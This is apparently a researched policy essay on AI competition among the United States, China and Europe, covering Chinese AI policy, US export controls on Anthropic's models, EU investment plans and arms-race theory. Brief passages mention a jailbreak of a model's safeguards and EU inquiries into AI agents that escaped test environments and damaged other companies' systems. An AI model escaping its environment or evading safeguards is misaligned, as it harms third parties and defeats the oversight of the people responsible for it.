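ChatGPT's release in late 2022 both attracted and frightened China's leaders, because a machine that writes fluently can spread ideas as well as track the people who hold them. Officials were cautious at first, restricting deepfakes and then making companies censor their models' inputs and outputs. At one point, a company had to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before releasing a model to the public, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times.

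By early 2024 American models had improved so much that Beijing worried more about missing out. Many Chinese companies were building on Llama, Meta's free model, and the Biden administration had just tightened its chip controls. That spring, officials pressured technology executives. One leading AI company got calls from ten government agencies in one month, all urging it to work on Chinese models.

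The government also made AI development easier. Regulators simplified the approval process and let companies with good records skip reviews of their training data. More than a dozen local governments offered researchers cheap computing time in state-run data centres, some of which contained restricted American chips that the authorities had bought through resellers. The internet regulator relaxed its rules for companies that wanted to train models abroad.

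According to the newspaper, Beijing believes that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's return as a great power. Triolo, the former American government analyst, goes further in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists. He thinks Chinese leaders probably see falling behind as an existential threat and increasingly believe the United States wants AGI to gain and use a decisive strategic advantage.

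Neither account comes from a Chinese official speaking on the record, but the fear they describe is easy to understand. The United States already controls the supply of the best chips and has used that position to slow China down. Even a Chinese leader with no opinion about superintelligence could therefore expect Washington to exploit a bigger lead. In the earlier algebra, this recent experience makes a high estimate of China's G seem reasonable.

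### What DeepSeek changed inside China

In January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek had relied little on the state, since most of its money came from a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, but the government embraced it anyway. "China finally has a model it can be proud of," the premier, Li Qiang, told officials, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. A month after the release, Xi called in Liang and other executives and told them to concentrate on AI, and more government money followed.

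The independent researcher Kristy Loke argues in DigiChina's collection that Chinese officials did not change their strategy after DeepSeek's success, although they could have concluded from it that start-ups do better when the government leaves them alone. The state still provides organisation and resources, and it still expects companies to make the breakthroughs.

Researchers who read the 2026 plan noticed that Chinese confidence had grown, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had mainly wanted not to be too far behind the United States.

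On 25 April 2025, Xi led the first study session on AI since 2018 for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. He spoke of winning superiority in AI and told officials to "face disparities head-on", according to a state media summary translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software so that it would control a complete AI system. The state-run China Daily summed up the goal as first-mover advantage, in a subheading to *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025).

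Xi was equally insistent that work on AI must be "strongly oriented toward applications". He listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a huge industrial system and a market with room to grow. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the summary of the Politburo session did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo, was an older specialist in computer vision. Toner cautions that this is only one brief glimpse of the party's thinking, and that the leaders may have left such topics out of a summary meant for the public.

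### AI Plus and the plan for 2026 to 2030

In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for AI Plus, an initiative to put AI into almost everything. It names six areas, including science, industry, consumption and government. The initiative aims for more than 70% of the country to be using new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). By 2035 it aims for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

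These percentages are a rough measure of AI use. They combine devices with AI agents, and a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails might count as much as one that has redesigned its whole factory. AI adoption in major Chinese industries had passed 80% by July 2026, according to Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how much more the industries produced.

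AI Plus is close to what Ding would recommend and may be an attempt to fix the weakness he sees in how China spreads new technology. It also encourages open-source AI, as CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) shows. A small manufacturer has less reason to delay using AI if it can download a good model for free.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) continues in the same direction. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*, and the final version promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced technologies. It is the first five-year plan since the United States imposed its chip controls. JPMorganChase highlights the plan's emphasis on self-reliance in semiconductors and computing power, which would let China replace the chips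 it can no longer buy.

Commentators disagree about how ambitious the plan is. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business publication, found its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest models. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing has put wide use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. But Rebecca Arcesati of the think tank MERICS expected a big bet on AI systems such as humanoid robots, and a lot of hype. Robots would suit China because it is running short of young workers. Arcesati warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

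### Is China racing for AGI?

China's 15th Five-Year Plan encourages work on AI agents and robots, then calls for exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translates as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The phrase could settle whether China is pursuing AGI, but people disagree on what it means. The research firm Trivium China prefers the first translation. Its *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

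In the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant objects that the phrase translated as "AGI" has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and that "general-purpose AI" is the better translation. The earlier uses are a good reason not to treat the phrase as a new policy. But general-purpose AI already exists, and a government would be less likely to talk of exploring paths to something that any Chinese citizen can download. "AGI" is therefore a plausible reading in 2026, even if it was a poor one in 2017.

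Either way, the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive this century would probably have written more about it. The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls the reference notable but concludes from its brevity that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term uses.

Some Chinese companies are much less reserved. Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and an investment of over $53bn, so it either wants to build the feared capability or wants investors to think it does. The announcement is weaker evidence of what the state wants. Alibaba rents out computing power, so its data centres, like American ones, could be profitable without superintelligence. Still, the government knows about the roadmap and could discourage it. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thinks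 officials tacitly support AGI, as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see none of the secrecy and control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who considers the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

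Loke agrees that China is not racing for AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, the government tried to make data and computing power available across the country, rather than giving a few chosen companies enormous resources to build AGI. She thinks Beijing expects to win the competition with the United States through adoption. According to JPMorganChase, Washington is betting that the best models will bring an unassailable advantage, while Beijing is betting that it will gain more by building AI into its industry and selling cheap systems to the rest of the world.

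Most of the evidence therefore favours adoption as the state's main aim, but the policies observed so far could also come from a government that wants to race for AGI and thinks it can't win yet. China is short of chips. A government that badly wanted AGI but could not match American spending on computing might also talk about applications, give away its models and wait for the Americans to show what works. China has caught up this way before. American companies led in social media until TikTok, built by Chinese engineers, overtook them.

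### What would tell the two apart

The most useful indicator of whether Beijing is pursuing adoption or AGI is how it allocates its best chips as its supply grows. If it is pursuing adoption, most of them would probably go to running existing models for businesses, hospitals and local governments. A state pursuing AGI would probably, at some point, divert chips from those users to one or two laboratories for very large training runs, even though this would slow AI Plus.

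China is building a shared pool of computing power, which some people call a national cloud, and hopes to connect hundreds of data centres to it by 2028. How the pool is used could help show which reading is right. Thousands of firms renting small amounts of time would support the adoption reading, while a single laboratory using a large part of the pool for months would support the other. The limited evidence from 2024 favours adoption, since local governments were then offering cheap computing time to many researchers at once.

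Other signs of a race are easier to see but also easier to misread. A race might lead the best Chinese laboratories to stop releasing open-weight models, but they might also do that just to make more money. The government might stop leading researchers from travelling or publishing, but it could also do so to protect trade secrets. These signs would be much stronger evidence of a race if several appeared together on the state's orders.

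A secret project could look like no project, so the lack of visible secrecy is weaker evidence that China doesn't have one. But China has a limited number of advanced chips and top researchers, and most of them work for well-known companies. If the state moved many of them into a hidden programme, Alibaba's and DeepSeek's public models would probably fall further behind. The four- to eight-month lag estimated earlier shows no sign of this so far.

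Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to if the American view that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

### Xi's offer of cooperation

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. The next day, Xi said in a keynote speech at the World AI Conference that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, 2026).

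He proposed that countries share technology openly, keep AI "always under human control", protect the diversity of cultures and agree on common rules, with an important role for the United Nations. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, joint centres for applying AI with groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The Daily Jagran reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

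There are reasons to think the concern about safety is sincere. At the Politburo session of April 2025, Xi had already spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges", which Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI describe as a first for the Chinese leadership. The official summary included a whole paragraph on safety, instead of the usual sentence or two, with calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It named no particular danger, so the leaders may have been thinking mostly of job losses or political content. But the party checks what every chatbot may say, so it has an obvious reason to fear an AI that ignores instructions.

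The proposals would also suit a country that is behind, because open sharing helps the follower more than the leader. In the same speech, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which would rule out the American chip controls. Washington tightened those controls in November, in the same week that Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen to deepen cooperation on AI, as AFP reported in The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. The joint centres and the BRICS platform could bring Chinese companies new customers and make Chinese technical standards more common, much as Washington hopes its own exports will do for American ones. The offer of training places is small by comparison, at 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

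Xi could mean what he said about human control and still have chosen proposals that help China catch up. The four proposals are weak evidence of whether he would restrain China's AI development, because none would limit the models that Chinese companies may train. An offer to let outsiders check China's largest training runs would be much harder to explain as a tactic for catching up, especially if Chinese models had already caught up with American ones.

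## Why Europe seeks its own place at the frontier

European leaders worry about depending on AI models that an American company or the American government could withhold, reprice or switch off. They rarely talk about using AI to dominate anyone. In June 2026 an order from Washington cut them off from two such models overnight, and the European Union has since discussed spending hundreds of billions of euros on alternatives. It has built few so far, and Europeans disagree about whether they need a frontier model at all.

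### Who got the restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. It first let a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, use the model to repair their own systems. Outside the United States, the UK's AI Security Institute also got access, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*.

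Several American banks had Mythos while European banks were still waiting, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have it, partly to keep competition fair. A bank without the model could not tell which of its flaws an attacker with similar AI would find. In early May, EU finance ministers pressed for access too, according to Reporter.gr's *ΕΕ*. The same week, the US government announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would join OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access to their new models.

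OpenAI soon offered the EU its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Anthropic was still deciding, as Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* describes. In late May, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then had to settle the terms, including how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see.

They had not finished when the US government intervened. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a sister model with safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order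 to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, this was by several accounts the first export control on particular AI models instead of chips.

The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic guessed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. But Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had also warned the Commerce Department about jailbreaks, so officials may have known more than Anthropic did.

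In late June, about 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back. Fable 5 returned for Europeans and everyone else from 1 July, after almost three weeks without access. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with Washington on releases of all its current and future models, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). The last condition gives the US government some influence over when Europeans get the next model.

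ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the original offer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. OpenAI moved faster, and ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra within a week of its launch, according to Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

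Europe did get access to Mythos, but five months passed between the model's first preview and ENISA's confirmed tests. Open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber skills by about as long, so European defenders may receive a restricted model at about the time criminals can download a similar one.

### A different kind of fear

Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, argued in Le Monde that the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire the version a customer relies on, or cut off access without notice. He wrote that access to Anthropic's models came back, but nobody asked Europeans. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises his column. Mistral would profit if Europeans took this advice, but the June order supports his argument. A German hospital could have lost Fable 5 even if it had no dispute with Washington, and its contract with Anthropic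 would not have protected its access.

Governments looked for ways to make this less likely. The European Commission said that American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). But servers in Vienna would probably not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic, as an American company, would still have had to obey the order.

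A cut-off would not yet be a disaster for most European firms. The European Central Bank found that 70% of the firms it surveyed used AI, but only 7% of euro-area firms used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). EU leaders want companies to use much more of it, which would probably make Europe richer but would also make the next cut-off more damaging.

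Europe's case for spending is therefore closer to ordinary insurance than America's or China's. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10% chance of a long cut-off that would cost Europe €200bn, and that a European substitute would save half of that. The substitute would be worth €10bn a year, even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. This case depends mostly on the chance that a supplier cuts Europe off, whereas the earlier argument for racing depended on the chance that the feared capability is possible.

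If the feared capability arrived, Europe's dependence would be more dangerous. An American laboratory might keep its best AI for its own research, or sell it only to customers the US government had approved. Mensch warns that if Europe accepts the status quo, it will get only "second tier export versions".

### What Europe has planned and built

The EU's plans are older than the June order. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a scheme to raise €200bn from public and private investors. It set aside €20bn for up to five gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April, with measures on computing power, data, skills and business use of AI.

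By November 2026, the plan had grown to seven gigafactories and about €30bn, but the EU was still preparing to set them up. It had set up 19 smaller AI factories, where researchers and start-ups can use supercomputers, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). In *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that the gigafactory plan was stalling.

At that summit, on 13 November, EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI. Von der Leyen told them that technological sovereignty would take at least €500bn of investment in chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models. She promised a financing proposal for the next summit, later that month, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, expects the proposed European Competitiveness Fund to play a decisive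 role, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The fund is part of the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, so its money would arrive more than a year after the summit.

Even €500bn is less than American companies' projected capital spending for 2026 alone, which Heffernan puts at $764bn. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the whole gigafactory budget in about 16 days.

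Private money is hard to find in Europe too. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), a paper prepared for the leaders noted that investors from outside the EU often finance large, risky projects when European investors cannot. A European champion could therefore end up with foreign owners. Another question in the paper was how public purchasing could support European suppliers. President Macron of France wants European AI companies to get their first big contracts at home.

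The EU estimates that its sovereign AI bill will cost up to €18bn, while a study for the trade body CCIA Europe puts the cost at €115bn over ten years, according to ITPro. Both figures need some caution, because most of CCIA's members are American companies that would lose business to European rivals, and the EU has a reason to make its own legislation look cheap.

### Building a frontier developer

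Mistral is Europe's best hope of a frontier laboratory. Its latest reported valuation was over €21bn, but its Large 4 model is about a year behind the American leaders. The best Chinese open-weight models are closer to the frontier, so a European company that lost access to its American model would get better performance from a free Chinese model than from Mistral's. Mistral's advantage is that neither the American nor the Chinese government can easily stop its next release.

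The article *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa* describes an October dispute among European technology executives over whether Europe should try to build its own frontier models. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells AI tools to law firms, called building a competitive frontier laboratory now "very wishful thinking". He would rather work out how to make money from the technology. Jarek Kutylowski of the German translation company DeepL replied that Europe needs its own models. He pointed out that software companies are already shifting money from engineers' salaries to AI models, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

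Von der Leyen had taken a similar position to Junestrand's in September, saying that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. But her €500bn estimate in November included advanced models, so the Commission seems to want Europe to build them as well as use them.

Europe's AI compute would have to grow very fast to catch up. If the world total doubles every nine months, it will be 16 times larger in three years. To raise its share from about 5% to 20% in that time, Europe would need 64 times as much compute as it has now. Europe 2031 projects that the power capacity of European AI data centres will grow roughly tenfold by 2031. Newer chips do more work with the same power, but the other regions will have them too.

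A laboratory that only wanted to stay a year behind the leaders would need much less. It could copy them, as Chinese laboratories have done with far fewer chips than the Americans. Europe's present plans might cover the cost, and Europe would have a reasonable substitute if it lost access to the leading models. But this would not protect it from an intelligence explosion, in which being a year behind could be very serious.

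Another proposal is a joint public laboratory, often called a CERN for AI after the physics centre near Geneva that European countries fund together. A single laboratory would avoid splitting scarce chips and researchers among many national projects, and it could put safety research ahead of sales. But its members would have to agree on where to put it, who could use a model with military value, and whether to match American salaries. The EU has spent almost two years preparing gigafactories without opening one, and a laboratory would probably take longer because it would also have to recruit a research team.

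### Specialising

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that full independence in AI, defined as control over every layer of the technology from chips and electricity to models, is implausible for virtually every state. An oil importer can usually find another seller, but several layers of AI have only one or two suppliers in the world. Späth thinks no country except the United States and China can realistically secure every layer, however much it spends. The others have to practise "managed dependency", which means choosing suppliers carefully, using more than one where they can, and negotiating better terms.

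He also thinks the AI race is two contests. The United States and China are competing for global dominance, so it matters to them who has the best model. Other countries mainly need AI that is good enough, and they can get it without building frontier models because open models catch up within months. He thinks most of these countries are wasting effort on a race they cannot win.

Späth's military examples only partly support this. Ukrainian drones can lock on to a moving target with a small onboard computer, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones. That is good evidence that a country can do a lot without a frontier model. But he also describes American planners using Claude with Palantir software to select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. If war planning comes to depend on such models, whether a model is good enough will depend on which models the enemy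 has.

The supply of good open models may not last either. Späth accepts that it depends on whether American companies can stop others from copying their models. It also depends on Chinese companies continuing to give theirs away. A European firm can keep using a model it has downloaded, but developers don't have to release newer ones.

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) is more hopeful about smaller powers. She expects defence spending to help their AI companies grow, and thinks a fall in the value of AI companies could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones. Countries would then compete more over how widely and how well they use AI. But she deliberately leaves AGI out of her analysis, so her paper is a better guide to a future in which the feared capability does not arrive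 soon.

Europe could also specialise in things that everyone else needs. It already has the best example in ASML, which dominates the market for lithography machines. ASML makes a profit, so this position costs taxpayers little, and a competitor would need many years to copy it.

It is harder to turn ASML into protection against a cut-off. If the Netherlands stopped exports, the machines already in Taiwan would keep making chips for some time, so the threat would hardly have mattered in a dispute that lasted less than three weeks. It might help deter a longer one. But ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in California, and Washington could withhold those in return. A shortage of advanced chips would also hurt the gigafactories, which will almost certainly need chips of American design. (The Dutch government already limits sales of the machines to China, largely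 at Washington's request.)

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no frontier developer, but it has had earlier access to American models than the EU. Its AI Security Institute was one of the first organisations outside the United States to test Mythos. It also helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Laboratories have a reason to cooperate, because the institute's testers may find a dangerous flaw before a criminal does. The institute's published results also give other governments rare evidence that does not come from the companies selling the models.

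The institute's influence depends on companies continuing to invite it. One of Bloomberg's sources, quoted by Business Standard, said the institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The June order made no exception for British citizens, although Britain is one of America's closest allies. The British government has set up a £500m fund for AI start-ups, which may produce useful companies but would not pay for much frontier training.

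The EU has more legal power than Britain but has so far had less access. Its AI Act requires developers of very capable models to submit them to testing by outside experts, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments and damaged other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). British testers could help the Commission understand the companies' answers. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can open formal investigations.

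### Leading a coalition for restraint

Europe has a stronger reason than either superpower to want a slower race. It has little chance of being first, so its expected gain from racing (G in the earlier algebra) is small, but it would suffer as much as anyone if an AI escaped human control. Many middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, are in a similar position.

A coalition of these countries would cost little compared with a frontier laboratory. Its members could refuse to buy models that had not passed agreed tests, share their own test results, and use their positions in the chip supply chain as leverage. Costa thinks the EU's experience with the AI Act can help it shape international standards, and has named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as forums for promoting the discussion. The leaders in Dublin also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google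 in 2023 and warned about the dangers of AI. But The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that they did not agree to ask anyone to slow down, and that they plan to return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

A coalition could start work within months, but it would have to win over the United States and China, which do not need its permission. Trump has rejected international regulation, and Xi's proposals would not limit what Chinese companies may train. The coalition's best means of pressure is access to its markets, but if Brussels blocked an American model, European businesses would lose it, just as they did in June. The EU would also find it awkward to threaten Anthropic after spending much of 2026 asking the company for more access. It has also postponed some of the AI Act's duties.

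Europe is mainly a supplier and customer of the American side, and its present plans would not make it a third competitor in the race. It is trying to partly protect itself from being cut off. It could slow the race, but so far it has mostly asked questions. If the Commission delayed the release of a major model until outside experts had tested it, and other middle powers did the same, laboratories would have to take the coalition seriously. If one developer got most of the gigafactories' chips for very large training runs, that would suggest Europe had decided to race.

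## How one side's precautions become the other's threat

The United States, China and Europe each defend their AI plans partly as precautions. Americans fear that a dictatorship will gain the feared capability, Chinese leaders fear that the United States will halt their country's rise, and Europeans fear losing access to the models they depend on. Even if all of them are sincere, none can check what the others intend, so one government's precaution gives another a reason to take its own. A race can start this way without anybody wanting one. There have been some clear examples since 2016, but much of what the three have built would probably have been built without any rival.

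### Why good intentions do not help

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022). In his account, the dilemma can arise even if no state wants conquest. A frightened state arms itself, and its neighbours prepare for the worst because they cannot be sure what the weapons are for. The first state then faces the threat it had feared. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis developed the idea and asked when states can escape the dilemma.

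Knowing that a country's weapons were only for defence would reassure its neighbours, but a government planning an attack would also call its weapons defensive. Even an honest promise binds only the leaders who make it, and the weapons may still be there when their successors take office.

In the First World War, Germany took an interest in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Both sides eventually used gas, which caused great suffering and gave neither much of an advantage.

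Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A state that builds a fort alarms its neighbours less than one that buys tanks, because a fort cannot be used to invade them.

AI does badly on the second point, because the same data centre can run a model that looks for cancer drugs or one that looks for flaws in a foreign power grid, and it looks the same from outside either way. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers, since Fearon expects models that find security flaws to be good at closing them too. If attackers do have the advantage, AI belongs in the most dangerous of Jervis's four categories. A state in that situation can make itself safer by attacking, according to adambrown.info's summary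 of *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, and a peaceful state cannot show that it is peaceful through its choice of weapons.

Governments also cannot count AI as they count missiles. Satellite photographs could settle the argument over the missile gap, but a photograph of a data centre gives only some idea of how much power it uses, and does not show which model is running inside or how good it is. Rendall and colleagues add that even direct tests of models are imprecise and often wrong, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. A state could also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival was already inside its networks, and both sides might then expect to win.

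The same problem arises with the speed of weapons. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what America should do if its competitors let machines make combat decisions and the machines were faster, even if they decided badly. An army that automated in response would lose some control over its own weapons and give its enemy a reason to automate further.

However, Glaser argues that a state can be right to arm even when it expects its rival to respond. Extra strength may deter an attack, and if China did intend to invade Taiwan, American restraint might encourage the invasion. The spiral describes two frightened states well but is a poor guide to dealing with an aggressive one, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a state is frightened or aggressive.

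### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who had driven ambulances in the First World War, devised a simple model of two countries arming against each other. If x and y are their levels of armament, then in the symmetrical version

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the speed at which the first country's armament grows. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's weapons, so k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax is the drag of cost, which gets heavier as the country acquires more. The last term, g, covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's weapons, such as an old grievance or, in the case of AI, the hope of making money. (These letters are unrelated to the k and G in the earlier algebra about whether to race.)

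The build-up stops when both speeds are zero. Because the two countries are identical here, this happens when each has

g/(a − k),

provided that k is smaller than a. Suppose a and g are both 1. If k is 0.5, each country stops at 2, and if k is 0.9, each stops at 10. The reaction is less than twice as strong, but the build-up is five times as large.

Overestimating a rival does more harm when both countries are nervous. If each side overestimates the other by 20%, a k of 0.9 effectively rises to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which is more than a, so the build-up never stops. In the calmer case, the same mistake would raise k from 0.5 to 0.6, and both countries would stop at 2.5 instead of 2.

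At first, the runaway case is hard to tell from the stable one. If both countries start from zero and time is measured in years, each has 1.8 after two years when k is 0.9 and 2.2 when k is 1.08. After ten years, the figures are 6.3 and 15.3.

Cost matters as well as fear. Private investors pay for most American data centres, so cost restrains the government less. If a, the restraint from cost, falls from 1 to 0.95 while k, the reaction to the rival, stays at 0.9, the stopping point doubles from 10 to 20.

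All these numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured k for AI, and it is unclear what x should measure. The countries in Richardson's model also react automatically. They cannot negotiate, hide their weapons, give up, or notice that they are in a spiral and stop. A large lead does not end the contest in the model, although people who fear a decisive strategic advantage expect that it would in reality. Each country in the model is a single actor, whereas American AI companies respond to one another at least as much as to China.

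The model is still useful for studying the historical record because it separates moves that respond to a rival (k) from moves a country would have made anyway (g). Better relations could slow a build-up that comes mostly from k, but one that comes mostly from g would continue even if the rival disappeared.

### Responses and parallel ambitions since 2016

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when China's State Council published its national AI plan. The table lists the main moves from 2016 to 2026 and the evidence on whether each was a response to a rival.

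| Date | Move | Response to a rival? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | US plan for AI research | Mostly parallel | Officials noted that China published more on deep learning, but mainly listed research priorities |
| July 2017 | China's national AI plan | Partly | The State Council cited other countries' strategies, and also slow growth and ageing |
| 2019 | US defence secretary asks technology firms to help the military with AI | Yes | He warned of China's ambitions (Transformer) |
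| 2021 | US commission proposes five times more Pentagon spending on AI | Yes | It cited "China's plans, resources and progress" (Transformer) |
| October 2022 | US chip controls | Yes | Officials designed them to restrict China |
| Spring 2024 | Beijing presses companies to build Chinese models | Yes | People involved described fear of American models and chip controls (Hindustan Times) |
| January 2025 | Stargate, a $500bn American data-centre project | Mostly parallel | Its backers announced it one day after DeepSeek released R1, too soon for a response |
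| February 2025 | France announces €109bn of AI investment | Yes, to America | President Macron compared it to Stargate |
| April 2025 | EU's AI Continent Action Plan | Unclear | The Commission wanted global leadership, but also had its own economic reasons |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Yes, in its wording | It opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" |
| August 2025 | China's AI Plus | Mostly parallel | It resembles Internet Plus, a Chinese initiative of 2015, and does not mention AGI (Transformer) |
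| March 2026 | China's five-year plan | Partly | Self-reliance in chips became more urgent after the American controls; spreading AI through industry has domestic reasons |
| November 2026 | EU leaders discuss €500bn for technology | Partly | The discussion followed the American cut-off in June, but the EU's plans are older |

Official documents probably make American policy look more reactive than it is, and Chinese policy look less reactive than it is. In Washington, naming China helps get money or votes, whatever the real motive. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Chinese planning documents tend to avoid naming the United States, even when they discuss shortages that American controls have made worse.

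Chips are the clearest example. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Chinese officials responded to the tighter limits of late 2023 by giving their developers more support, according to the Hindustan Times article. American policy therefore encouraged some of the state support that Americans worry about, although China had wanted its own chips before the restrictions, as the State Council said in 2017.

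### What DeepSeek changed in America

DeepSeek's R1 is a good test of how Americans react, because it surprised them on a known date, 20 January 2025. R1 was itself a kind of response to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which was the company's first model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Soviet physicists had learned from the American hydrogen bomb in much the same way. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months after o1, and fear of America need not have had much to do with it.

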